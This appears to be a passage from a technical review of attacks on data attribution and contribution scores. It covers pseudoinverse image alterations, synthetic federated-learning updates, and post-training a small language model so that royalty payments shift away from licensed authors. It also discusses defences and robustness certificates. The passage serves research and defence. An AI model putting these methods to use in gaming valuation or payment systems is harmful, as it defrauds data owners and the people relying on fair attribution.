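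The theorem concerns queries and their sensitivity. A query is a function of a dataset, and its sensitivity is the most its answer can change when one entry changes. Do and colleagues looked for a very sensitive operation and chose inversion. For example, 1/x rises from 100 to 1,000 as x falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

A greyscale image is a matrix of pixel values. Most such matrices have no inverse, so the attack uses the pseudoinverse. Any matrix can be written as X = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the patterns that make up the image. The pseudoinverse is

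X⁺ = VΣ⁺Uᵀ,

where Σ⁺ replaces every nonzero strength s with 1/s. The faintest patterns in the original become the strongest in the result. The seller does this for each colour channel, rescales the result and submits it with the original label. It needs neither a model nor other people's data.

The connection to the theorem is loose, because the theorem concerns numbers computed from a whole dataset, not altered images, and rescaling removes the unlimited growth that made inversion attractive. The altered images also look nothing like the originals, whereas a person could still recognise the images altered by the Outlier Attack.

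Do and colleagues tested the attack on three image networks, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-v2, training all layers. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The table gives actual memorization scores for VGG-11, estimated from 100 networks per run. The gains are average increases over unaltered images.

| Dataset | Score of unaltered images | Gain, 10 images altered | Gain, 100 altered | Gain, 1,000 altered |
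|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

When Do and colleagues substituted ten images from a different dataset, the gain was at most 0.08. With ten altered MNIST images, the pseudoinverse gain was 0.62 on VGG-11, 0.51 on ResNet-18 and 0.34 on MobileNet-v2. With 100 altered images, the gains differed less between networks, ranging from 0.34 to 0.36 on MNIST and from 0.18 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10.

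The gain per image falls as the seller alters more of them, perhaps because a network that has trained on many altered images can classify another one it hasn't seen. The networks also trained for only five epochs on MNIST and ten on the other datasets, which may have been too short to memorise all the altered images. But a seller paid in proportion to the score would still earn more by altering more images. On MNIST, altering ten images gains 6.2 points in total, and altering a thousand gains 200.

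The proxies allow a comparison with more attacks. This table shows the results for ResNet-18 with ten altered images.

| Proxy | Dataset | Unaltered score | Pseudoinverse gain | Other dataset | Maximum distance | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curvature | MNIST | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Loss curvature | SVHN | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Loss curvature | CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
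| Confidence | MNIST | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| Confidence | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Confidence | CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| Privacy | MNIST | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Privacy | SVHN | 0.49 | 0.46 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Privacy | CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

"Maximum distance" searches pixel by pixel for an image as different as possible from the original. DeepFool makes roughly the smallest change that causes a network to misclassify an image. DeepFool had almost no effect, although the Outlier Attack raised other attribution scores with similar changes. This is probably because DeepFool barely crosses one network's decision boundary, so another network can often classify the image correctly without having been trained on it.

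The pseudoinverse attack is no longer the strongest when the seller alters 1,000 images. On MNIST with ResNet-18, its confidence gain was 0.70, compared with 0.86 for images from another dataset. The altered images made up at most 2% of the training set in all these experiments, and the pseudoinverse attack never lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 1.6 points.

### Strange images or sensitive operations?

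Do and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the high sensitivity of inversion. A comparison with random noise on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 gives this some support. Ten noise images had an average curvature score of 0.13, only slightly above the 0.09 of unaltered images, while ten pseudoinverse images scored 0.36. But this comparison uses only one proxy, and proxies can disagree. For example, the maximum-distance images in the table lowered the curvature score on CIFAR-10 but raised the confidence score by 0.39.

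A test on text suggests the opposite. Do and colleagues replaced each token's number t in news articles with −t, modulo the vocabulary size. The confidence score on BERT rose from 0.04 to 0.55 with ten altered articles. But this operation isn't especially sensitive, since changing t by one changes −t by exactly one. Turning the articles into gibberish may be enough for the attack to work.

The pseudoinverse attack's advantage also looks smaller when measured by rank. With 100 altered images on ResNet-18, it moved images from around the 50th percentile of confidence scores to above the 99th on every dataset. Images from another dataset reached at least the 97th, so unusual images could fool a market that paid by rank almost as easily.

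The experiments therefore show that the attack works on networks but hardly test the theory. A proper test would involve training networks to different levels of accuracy and stability and comparing their scores, and also comparing sensitive and insensitive operations that make images look equally strange. Across the three architectures, the gain from the attack had no clear relationship with accuracy. ResNet-18 was the most accurate on CIFAR-10, but VGG-11 had the largest gain with 100 altered images.

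The attack may work less well on some convex models. A regularised logistic regression with far fewer weights than examples often can't fit one strange image without misclassifying others. If the model misclassifies the image whether or not the image was in its training set, the memorization score is zero. Deep networks are flexible enough to memorise the image, which helps the attacker.

A high score for a pseudoinverse image is accurate, since the network needs to train on that image in order to classify it. The mistake in the market is treating this need as evidence of value. Do and colleagues object that a buyer shouldn't reject images just because they look meaningless, since some meaningless-looking images are useful for training. That is true, but it doesn't make pseudoinverse images useful, and the experiments don't test whether an automatic filter for unusual images would catch them.

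### Inflating a participant's contribution

In federated learning, organisations such as hospitals train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains it further on its own data and returns the change in the weights. The server then averages these updates, counting those from larger datasets more heavily.

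*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* describes an attack by one client on two measures of contribution. The federated Shapley value adapts Data Shapley to score clients instead of examples, adding up each client's scores from every round. Leave-one-out compares the model's performance with and without a client's update.

If E is the contribution measure, g_t the client's honest update in round t and ĝ_t the altered one, the attacker wants to maximise

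Σ [E(ĝ_t) − E(g_t)], summed over the rounds,

while keeping final accuracy within a small tolerance of its honest value. The altered update must also resemble other clients' updates in direction and length. The client can't compute E, so it optimises a substitute. It uses a pretrained image generator, which turns a list of numbers z into a small batch of synthetic images, and adjusts z to minimise the sum of three terms:

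- 1 − cos(g_z, g†), which is small when the batch's gradient g_z points in the same direction as a reference update g†
- | ‖g_z‖ − ‖g†‖ |, which keeps the gradient's length normal
- the ordinary classification loss on the synthetic images.

The client chooses labels that are rare or missing in its own data, then trains on the real and synthetic images together. For g† it can use the latest change in the shared model, w_t − w_{t−1}. Taken literally, this has the wrong sign, because training moves the weights against the gradient, so the batch would undo the previous round. More importantly, the algorithm's description instead defines g† as the median of the honest clients' updates, which the attacker is not supposed to see.

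#### Smoothness in place of convexity

Gao and colleagues argue that a synthetic update aligned with the direction of training should improve the model, and that the contribution measures reward improvement. They assume a smooth loss, meaning that its gradient changes at no more than some rate β. If the loss is F and the client moves the weights from w to w − ηd, then

F(w − ηd) ≤ F(w) − η∇F(w)ᵀd + (β/2)η²‖d‖².

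Anywhere on a smooth loss surface, convex or not, a small enough step lowers the loss when d has a positive inner product with the gradient. For example, if β = 10, the gradient and d both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.5, then any step size η below 0.1 is guaranteed to lower the loss.

The guarantee covers one step and doesn't establish that the synthetic update helps more than the honest update it partly replaces, so the score need not rise. Convexity wouldn't guarantee a rise either. Even if every run ended at the same minimum, the federated Shapley value would still depend on the path, because it sums contributions made during training.

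#### Results on three datasets

The main experiments have ten clients, each with about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. The attacker is the client with the lowest federated Shapley value in an honest run. The clients' shares add up to 1, so an equal share would be 0.10.

| Dataset | Network | Attacker's share | Attacker's rank | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.055 → 0.168 | 10 → 2 | 76.8% → 77.6% |
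| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 0.000 → 0.076 | 10 → 6 | 70.1% → 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.000 → 0.116 | 10 → 4 | 71.6% → 69.7% |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.000 → 0.074 | 10 → 6 | 73.1% → 72.2% |
| FashionMNIST | WRN-28-10 | 0.000 → 0.089 | 10 → 7 | 64.5% → 60.1% |
| FashionMNIST | VGG16 | 0.000 → 0.107 | 10 → 5 | 73.2% → 69.6% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.000 → 0.093 | 10 → 6 | 84.1% → 81.2% |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 0.000 → 0.095 | 10 → 7 | 75.7% → 77.7% |
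| SVHN | VGG16 | 0.000 → 0.126 | 10 → 6 | 83.5% → 81.1% |

Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest value before calculating shares, so the client ranked last gets zero even if it contributed something. The starting share of 0.055 in the top row doesn't fit this rule.

Choosing the lowest-ranked client as the attacker also exaggerates the effect, because a client that came last partly by chance will tend to do better in any new run. On SVHN with WRN-28-10, for instance, adding random noise moved the attacker from tenth to seventh, the same rank it reached with the real attack, though its share was only 0.034. Repeated honest runs would show how much of the rise is due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because the share rose steadily as the client used more synthetic data, from a quarter to four times the normal amount.

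The attack preserved accuracy less consistently than the abstract suggests. Accuracy fell in six of the nine settings, by up to 4.4 points, and rose in the other three, by up to 7.1 points. The attack also raised the attacker's leave-one-out score, but Gao and colleagues report this only for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

#### Following the crowd

Much of the gain may come from sending updates that point in a similar direction to the other clients' updates. In a separate comparison, an attacker that started last and copied the reference direction, without synthetic images, reached a share of 0.105, compared with 0.163 for the full attack. This fits the argument from smoothness, though Gao and colleagues don't measure how much each synthetic update improves the model.

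They also adapted the Shadow and Outlier Attacks, which target individual examples. When the attacking client started in last place, these attacks gave it shares of 0.113 and 0.080, compared with 0.155 for the synthetic images. Altering single examples helps less here because the server receives only the update computed from all of a client's data.

*ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a client can gain credit by predicting the next shared update. The attacker estimates the update from earlier models and sends back that prediction instead of training on its own data. In one test this took 0.004 seconds per round, while honest training took 1.10 seconds. The attack raised the client's scores under five contribution measures, including the federated Shapley value and leave-one-out.

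Their proofs cover only measures that compare the direction of a client's update with that of the average. A client can raise its score on these measures by making its update longer. Suppose two clients with equal weight send updates of length 1, one pointing north and the other east. Each update has a cosine of 0.71 with the average. If the second client triples the length of its update, its cosine rises to 0.95 and the first client's falls to 0.32. The proofs use only geometry and the fact that the server takes a weighted average, so they do not depend on convexity.

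### Is the extra credit undeserved?

If a client's synthetic images improve the shared model, a higher contribution score may be accurate. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility about their own attack in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. Their client knows the server's validation data and optimises its update directly on them. Since this lowers the shared model's loss, they conclude that the client "does deserve the elevated score". But validation data are a fair test only if nobody trains on them, so the improvement may not extend to new data.

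Gao and colleagues' attacker doesn't see the test data, which makes a real contribution more plausible. The attacker's generator was trained on images from the same domain as the task, so it can supply information about classes that the client lacks. The group may have benefited where accuracy rose, but a hospital consortium that pays for rare real cases would object to paying for generated ones. One could measure the benefit by training the shared model several times with the client's honest updates, with its altered ones and without the client.

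Contribution scores may also carry little information even without an attack. Pejo and colleagues assigned five clients different levels of label noise, from entirely correct labels to entirely random ones. With ordinary averaging, the client with correct labels had an approximate Shapley share of 0.203 and the client with random labels had 0.189, a difference well within the variation between runs.

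### Filters and truthful scores

Gao and colleagues tested one defence, a filter that discards updates far from the bulk of the others. It caught the attacker at most 2% of the time, while guessing one client at random in each round would catch it 10% of the time. The filter does worse than chance because the attacker deliberately keeps its updates close to the others, while honest clients with unusual data stand out. Xu and colleagues found six countermeasures inadequate against their own attack, including extended versions of two widely used robust averaging rules.

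Secure aggregation reveals only the combination of the clients' updates, so the server can't inspect individual ones. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and Graell i Amat, 2026) proposes two contribution scores that work under this restriction and reports that they detect misbehaviour better than existing scores.

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to make honesty the best strategy for clients. It studies systems that calculate scores by retraining on many subsets of the clients' data. Most common scores are weighted sums of the resulting performances, so a client can raise its score by supplying better data for subsets with positive weights and damaged data for subsets with negative weights. On three tabular datasets, this raised the attacker's Shapley value by up to 210%. The attack depends only on the scoring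 formula, so it applies to both convex models and deep networks.

Their alternative, Truth-Shapley, calculates each client's total score only from models trained on clients' complete datasets. There is then no subset in which a client would gain by damaging its data, and the attack had no effect in the experiments. But the proof that clients benefit from honesty assumes that each client believes its real data are the best it can offer for improving the model, and a client with a good image generator may not believe this.

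## Post-training a language model to shift payments between data owners

A company that trains a language model on both licensed and free books saves money if attribution scores favour the free ones. Keating and colleagues show that a developer can shift the scores this way through post-training (further training after the main run). In their experiments, fine-tuning a small model on the licensed books and making it unlearn the free ones cut payments for the licensed books by up to 62.5%. Like the rank attack on logistic regression, this attack changes the model, not the data, but here the developer trains every layer of a network and never computes an attribution score.

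### Payment for each generated token

*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed dividing royalties for AI-generated music among the training pieces with the highest attribution scores. It compared splitting the money among the top k equally, in proportion to score, and with weights that fall with rank. Keating and colleagues use the equal split with k = 1,000, so the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples for each generated token they score share the payment equally. The authors' share is the usual compensation share, but with generated tokens instead of test points and the examples from the authors' books, D_A, instead of one provider's examples. Examples from the free books, D_free, take the remaining places and cost the developer nothing.

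An independent attributor has authentic copies of the books and scores the model that wrote the text, so the developer can influence the payments only through post-training. Keating and colleagues also assume that the developer doesn't know the attribution method and never sees a score or a bill. A real developer would at least know what it had paid and could learn from that.

### Why a text scores lower once the model fits it better

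The weaker attack only fine-tunes on the authors' books, minimising

L_F(θ′) = average of L(z, θ′) over D_A.

The stronger attack also unlearns the free books, by subtracting their loss:

L_FU(θ′) = average of L(z, θ′) over D_A − average of L(z, θ′) over D_free.

The subtracted term rewards the model for predicting the free books badly. Since cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, training could keep raising it indefinitely and ruin the model. Keating and colleagues therefore cap the length of the unlearning gradient at a constant C in each update. A larger C means stronger unlearning, and C = 0 leaves only the fine-tuning.

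The loss gradient for a token usually shrinks as the model gives the correct token a higher probability p. Fine-tuning should therefore shrink the gradients of the authors' texts, and unlearning should enlarge those of the free texts. In a hypothetical example, a passage's score is its similarity to the generated text multiplied by 1 − p. A passage from an author's book has a similarity of 0.9, and one from a free book has a similarity of 0.3.

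| Stage | Author's 1 − p | Author's score | Free text's 1 − p | Free text's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| After fine-tuning and unlearning | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

If only the top passage is paid for, the author gets the whole payment before post-training and nothing after fine-tuning. Under a proportional split, the author's share falls from 75% to 43% after fine-tuning, and then to 27% with unlearning. The author's passage is still three times as similar to the generated text as the free passage is.

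The developer doesn't need access to the attribution method because it only has to change how well the model fits each text. The scores should then move in the same direction under any method whose scores grow with gradient length. The table is a simplification because post-training a network also changes the directions of the gradients, and therefore their similarities. Keating and colleagues report payments but no gradient lengths, so their results support this explanation only indirectly.

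However, two earlier results are consistent with it. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, giving one example extra weight in training rarely raised its rank. Keating and colleagues instead train against the data they want to promote. The Outlier Attack of Wang and colleagues, which also worked on NanoGPT, makes examples hard to fit by altering them instead of the model.

### How LoGra computes scores

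Keating and colleagues measured payments with TRAK and LoGra. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoGra to make influence functions practical for large language models. Both methods project each gradient onto fewer dimensions. TRAK projects the whole gradient, while LoGra uses the structure of each layer's gradient to get the projection without computing the full gradient.

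If a layer receives the inputs xₜ for token t, and dₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, the gradient for its weights is

Σₜ dₜ xₜᵀ.

LoGra first projects the inputs and the derivatives separately, with two small matrices Pᵢ and Pₒ, and then multiplies the results:

Σₜ (Pₒdₜ)(Pᵢxₜ)ᵀ.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has about 17 million entries. If each projection keeps 64 numbers, as in the large-model experiments of Choe and colleagues, LoGra stores only 4,096. Writing P for the two projections combined and g for a gradient, the score is

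(P g_test)ᵀ (P H Pᵀ)⁻¹ (P g_train),

which is positive for helpful examples. Choe and colleagues estimate H from the products of the training gradients with themselves.

An attributor can save the projected training gradients once and reuse them for every new output. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the gradients for a billion tokens took up 3.5 terabytes. Comparing them with new outputs was about 6,500 times faster than with the best earlier method that could run at that size.

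Neither LoGra nor TRAK is very accurate even without an attack. Deng and colleagues tested both on two music generators by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.35 and 0.41 for LoGra, and 0.30 and 0.37 for TRAK.

### Results on twenty books

Keating and colleagues trained a NanoGPT with about 11 million parameters from scratch, for 41 epochs, on the 20 most downloaded books from Project Gutenberg. Each token is a single character. All the books are actually free, but the researchers treated 15 as belonging to paid authors and 5 as free, and repeated this with five different divisions. They had the model continue ten excerpts from each book for 256 characters each, and scored five positions in every continuation.

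The payments in the table are the authors' share of each dollar.

| Model | Next-character accuracy on authors' books | Judge names the right book | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.681 | 0.674 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.605 | 0.824 | $0.65 (−9.1%) | $0.67 (−6.9%) |
| Weak unlearning, C = 0.01 | 0.580 | 0.792 | $0.47 (−35.8%) | $0.61 (−15.3%) |
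| Strong unlearning, C = 0.1 | 0.484 | 0.821 | $0.26 (−62.5%) | $0.60 (−16.7%) |

After strong unlearning, TRAK assigns almost three quarters of the money to a quarter of the books. One author's payment fell from 13 cents to 1 cent, but this was the largest loss of any author, so a typical author would lose less.

Keating and colleagues report no error bars. The large TRAK effects are unlikely to be noise, since they grow steadily with the strength of unlearning. The 7% to 9% falls from fine-tuning alone are less certain. Training the original model slightly longer on all 20 books would show how much the shares change without an attack.

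The authors' original share of 72 cents is weak evidence that the scores were right before the attack. The authors own 75% of the books and supplied 75% of the prompts, so a method that paid every book equally, whatever the model wrote, would give them 75 cents. In a smaller but more informative demonstration, Keating and colleagues trained a model only on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, then fine-tuned it on *Star Wars* and made it unlearn *Romeo and Juliet*. Even before this attack, TRAK gave Shakespeare more than half the money for a passage about Luke and the Death Star. The attack cut George Lucas's share for that passage from 45 cents to 10.

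#### Why LoGra moves less

Under LoGra, strong unlearning saves the developer 12 cents per dollar and weak unlearning saves 11, but strong unlearning lowers the model's accuracy by ten points more than weak unlearning does. A developer who didn't know the attribution method could easily damage its model for almost no extra saving.

Keating and colleagues don't explain the difference between the methods, but the formulas suggest a reason. In LoGra, the matrix H is built from the same gradients that the attack lengthens. Suppose the free texts have gradients in a direction that no other text shares, and unlearning doubles their length. The entry of H for that direction quadruples. LoGra divides by this entry, so without damping, each free text's score for the same generated token would halve and the attack would backfire. Real texts share many directions and LoGra uses damping, so H would only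 partly offset the longer gradients.

TRAK (Park et al.) multiplies by 1 − pᵢ after applying the inverse matrix, so the matrix cannot offset that factor. Repeating the attack on a version of TRAK without the factor would test this explanation and require no new training.

### Does the model keep the value of the authors' books?

Keating and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the developer still gets the value of the authors' data. Their two measures of that value moved in opposite directions. Accuracy at predicting the next character in unseen passages from the authors' books fell from 0.681 to 0.484, which means about 60% more errors. But GPT-4o, acting as the judge, matched the model's continuations to the right book more often than before.

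The judge received a continuation and a list of 20 titles, and had to name the book that the text sounded like. It did not rate quality or compare the continuations with the originals. Because the books are so famous, a character's name, such as Ishmael, may be enough to identify one even if the prose is poor.

Overfitting would explain both results. A model that has memorised parts of the authors' books can reproduce recognisable passages while getting worse at predicting passages it hasn't seen. Keating and colleagues suspect overfitting in the fine-tuned model. If they are right, the developer has kept some value, but as memorised text, which is the form authors are most likely to object to.

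They also argue that the attacked model gets relatively more of its value from the authors. That can be true even while the absolute value falls, because unlearning reduces what the model gets from the free books. A better baseline would be a model trained only on the five free books. It would learn English spelling and common words, and might predict the authors' books about as well as the attacked model does. If so, strong unlearning would have destroyed most of what the authors contributed to prediction.

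Weak unlearning makes a stronger case for a successful attack, because it cut payments by 36% under TRAK and left accuracy at 0.580. That is still a large loss of accuracy for a company that sells a general-purpose model, though one that sells imitations of particular authors might accept it.

### One example's rank or the whole bill

Yadav and colleagues' attacker has to differentiate the scoring formula at every step to promote one chosen example. The developer in Keating and colleagues' attack only wants to reduce the total paid to authors, no matter which free text gets the money instead, so each update needs only ordinary gradients from two sets of books. This makes the attack practical on a network with over 50 times as many parameters as the largest classifier Yadav and colleagues attacked.

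Post-training takes less computation than the rank attack but gives less control. The rank attack usually put its chosen image first while lowering accuracy by at most three points. Post-training only moved payments between large groups of texts and lowered accuracy by 8 to 20 points, though on a different task.

The mechanism does not require a non-convex loss, since gradients also shrink as the fit improves in logistic regression. A gradient check could expose the post-training of a logistic regression model, but language model training has no agreed endpoint to check against.

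The attributor could still compare the model's loss on each book. Keating and colleagues argue that a developer could defend both operations as ordinary engineering. That defense is plausible for fine-tuning on licensed books, which reduced the payments by less than a tenth. It is less plausible for unlearning, because companies usually want a model to forget text that they have no right to use, and these books cost nothing.

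### Scoring by direction instead of length

Gradient length can distort attribution scores in large language models even without an attack. A sequence's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so a few badly predicted tokens can dominate it. Choe and colleagues found that plain influence functions often gave the highest scores to outliers with large gradients, so they divided each score by a measure of the training example's self-influence. According to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses cosine similarity to keep long answers from dominating.

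In the two-passage example, cosine scores would stay at 0.9 and 0.3 however well the model fitted each passage. Normalisation can overrate texts the model already knows, but there is evidence that it improves scores overall. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched 365 million training passages for those that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to factual questions. They then trained the model for one more step on each of the top ten passages. A step raised the probability of the answer by an average of 0.04 percentage points for passages found with unnormalised gradients and 1.95 for passages found with normalised gradients.

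Keating and colleagues don't report a test against normalised scores. Some of the effect might survive normalisation, because post-training can change a gradient's direction as well as its size. A few badly predicted tokens can still determine the direction of a passage's gradient after normalisation, and a developer can influence which tokens those are.

### From 11 million parameters to billions

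The NanoGPT experiment shows that ordinary post-training can redirect payments in a fully trained network, but it gives little idea of how large the effect would be in a commercial model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) offers some support for using small models to predict the behavior of larger ones. Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets. Across the datasets, the losses of models with 57 million parameters closely followed those of models with 760 million. Models with 40 million parameters were less reliable predictors on two of the six tests, and this NanoGPT is much smaller still. The study also varied the training data, whereas this attack varies what the developer does after training.

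Large models do seem to have smaller gradients for text they have learned well, which is the basic requirement for this attack. Chang and colleagues found that the top-scoring passages were less often relevant for the most common facts than for moderately common ones. They suggest that the model may have learned the common facts early, leaving only small gradients by the end of training. If a model learned something thoroughly from an author's work, that author could therefore lose payments even if nobody attacked the scores.

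TRAK's large response may not carry over to larger models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the factor corresponding to 1 − pᵢ ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0, so it could change the ratio between two scores by a factor of at most 1.7. Unlearning might widen that range. Few attributors would choose TRAK at this size, however, because when searching 19.6 million sentences for those stating a given fact, it almost never placed one in the top ten.

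Unlearning could do more or less damage to a larger model than it did to NanoGPT. NanoGPT learned all its English from 20 books, so forgetting five of them probably damaged its general grasp of the language. A large model has many other sources for spelling and grammar and might forget a few books with less harm. Its developer might also avoid unlearning valuable text by adding a small set of disposable free texts that resemble the authors' work and unlearning only those. With 1,000 paid places per token, a few thousand such texts might be enough to take many of the places, provided their gradients still pointed in roughly the right direction. Keating and colleagues plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

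## Robustness certificates for attribution scores

A robustness certificate for an attribution score is a proven limit on how far the score can move if the training data change by no more than a stated amount. With such a limit, a developer could base payments only on rankings that small changes to the data could not have reversed. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, derive limits for convex models and then try to extend them to networks. They certify the order of 68.7% of pairs of training images for a ResNet-18, and call these the first certificates for neural network attribution that are tight enough to be useful. But they trained only a linear classifier within the ResNet-18, and the certificate doesn't cover the main attacks.

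### Intervals for a convex model

Li, Li and Chen measure changes to the data by Wasserstein distance. Each of the n training examples has weight 1/n, and the distance between two datasets is the smallest possible total of weight times distance moved when turning one into the other. In the four-number example, changing the 10 to 11 moves a quarter of the weight by 1, so the distance is 0.25.

The robust interval for a training example runs from the lowest to the highest influence score it could have in a model trained on any data within distance ε of the real data. In the example with four numbers, a change of size ε moves the mean θ by at most ε. The score of the value 10 for the test value 2 is (θ − 2)(10 − θ). With ε = 0.25, θ lies between 3.75 and 4.25, so the score lies between 10.94 and 12.94.

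Most models have no such simple formula, so Li, Li and Chen use a first-order estimate. Their sensitivity kernel S(z′) is the rate at which the score changes as a little weight moves from the existing data to a point z′. Moving weight from one point to another changes the score in proportion to the difference in S between them. If K is the steepest slope of S, the interval is therefore

I(z, z_test) ± εK,

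with an error that they put at order ε². For the value 10, S(z′) = 4(z′ − 4), which has a slope of 4. The estimated interval is 12 ± 1, close to the exact one.

In general the kernel is

S(z′) = uᵀ(H_z′ − H)v + wᵀH_test v + uᵀH_z w,

where u, v and w are H⁻¹ times the gradients of the test point, the scored example z and the new point z′, and a subscript on H marks the Hessian of a single example's loss. The first term reflects the curvature that z′ brings with it. The other two arise because the parameters move, which changes the gradients of the test point and of z. Li, Li and Chen point out that earlier work left these two terms out.

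The published kernel also ignores how the curvature of all the existing examples changes when the parameters move, which happens unless the loss is quadratic. In logistic regression this change adds another term of order ε, the same order as the interval's width, so the claimed accuracy holds for squared loss but not in general for logistic regression. The algorithm also estimates K only from pairs of training examples, and S may be steeper elsewhere. Both problems look fixable, but they mean the published intervals can be too narrow even for a convex model.

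Removing an example also counts as a change to the data, with a size of at most D/n, where D is the largest distance between two possible examples. If terms of order ε² are negligible, the interval for ε = D/n should therefore contain the score the example would have in a model trained without it. With four numbers, these terms are too large to ignore. Taking D as 9, the interval for the value 10 runs from 3 to 21, but without the 10 the mean is 2 and the score is 0. With 250 copies of each number, the interval runs from 11.96 to 12.04 and contains the new score of 11.98.

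### Rare directions in network features

Retraining a network on slightly different data can lead to a different solution, which a first-order interval cannot predict. Li, Li and Chen therefore keep the trained weights fixed and study a simplified TRAK score,

τ = φ(z_test)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(z), with C = (1/n) Σ φ(zⱼ)φ(zⱼ)ᵀ + λI.

Here φ(z), the feature vector of example z, is its gradient at the trained weights, and C is the covariance matrix of these features with a damping term. This version omits the factor 1 − pᵢ and TRAK's averaging over several models.

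The matrix C⁻¹ magnifies features with low variance. Suppose two features have variances of 1 and 0.0001 after damping, and both the test example and a training example have features (1, 0.01). The score is 1 × 1 / 1 + 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 2. The table shows what happens if one of the training example's features rises by 0.01. Its last column gives that rise in units of the feature's standard deviation.

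| Feature changed | New score | Change in score | Ordinary distance | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The variances in this example differ by a factor of 10,000, and two changes of equal ordinary size can have effects that differ a hundredfold. A guarantee for all changes of a given ordinary size has to allow for the worst direction, so it gives a very wide interval. For the ResNet-18 features, the condition number of C, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, was about 271,000. The intervals based on ordinary distance were so wide that they all overlapped, and Li, Li and Chen could not certify any pair.

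Li, Li and Chen report that ordinary distance amplifies sensitivity 10,000 times. They attribute this to the features that deep networks learn, but part of it comes from the classifier and the damping. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients for the ten classes add up to zero for each input feature. The 5,130 gradient entries therefore include 513 directions in which no example can vary, and in those directions C contains only the damping term λ. Li, Li and Chen set λ to 0.0001, and the amplification they report is exactly 1/λ. A larger λ would have reduced that figure without any change to the network. No real edit could exploit those 513 directions, though other directions with small but nonzero variance may pose a problem.

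### A distance that follows the data's spread

The last column of the table shows how Li, Li and Chen solve the problem. They replace ordinary distance with

d(z, z′) = √[(φ(z) − φ(z′))ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(z) − φ(z′))],

which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance. It divides a change in each direction by the standard deviation of the data in that direction. In the example, both changes now alter the score by 1 per unit of distance.

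Let s(z) = φ(z)ᵀC⁻¹φ(z) be the self-influence of example z. Its square root is the distance of φ(z) from the origin in the metric defined by C⁻¹. If a training example moves by a distance d in this metric, its score changes by at most √s(z_test) · d. In the numerical example, s(z_test) is 2, so the bound is about 1.41 per unit of distance, slightly above the actual change.

The certificate itself concerns a different change, in which the scored example stays as it is while weight moves among the training data. This alters C. The sensitivity kernel is then, apart from its sign and a constant, the product of two similarities, one between z′ and the test example and one between z′ and the scored example. The slope of such a product is at most

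K = 2 √s(z_test) · √s(z) · R,

where R is the largest √s of any training example. Examples with high self-influence therefore get wide intervals, which makes self-influence a measure of how unstable a score might be. Li, Li and Chen say they prove that self-influence equals the constant governing stability. Strictly, they prove an upper bound that contains its square root along with two other factors.

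The bound gets weaker for test images unlike the training data, because their self-influence can be very large. Li, Li and Chen regard this as appropriate, since attributions for such images are unstable. But their algorithm caps a test image's self-influence at twice the largest training value. This cap, which they call conservative, can make the interval narrower than the theorem requires. If a test image's self-influence is eight times the largest training value, the interval is half the required width, so the algorithm may certify rankings that the theorem doesn't support.

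### What the 68.7% means

Li, Li and Chen certify a pair of training images for a given test image if the intervals for their scores don't overlap. This is a strict test, because two scores often move together. In the four-number model with ε = 0.25, the estimated intervals for the values 1 and 2 are −6 ± 1.25 and −4 ± 1, which overlap. But the difference between the scores is θ − 2, so the order cannot change until the mean falls by 2. Bounding the difference directly would certify more pairs.

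The share of pairs that passed was 68.7% with the new distance and 0% with ordinary distance. The table gives the sensitivity constants from this experiment and from a smaller one in the appendix. The theory predicts a reduction proportional to the square root of the condition number.

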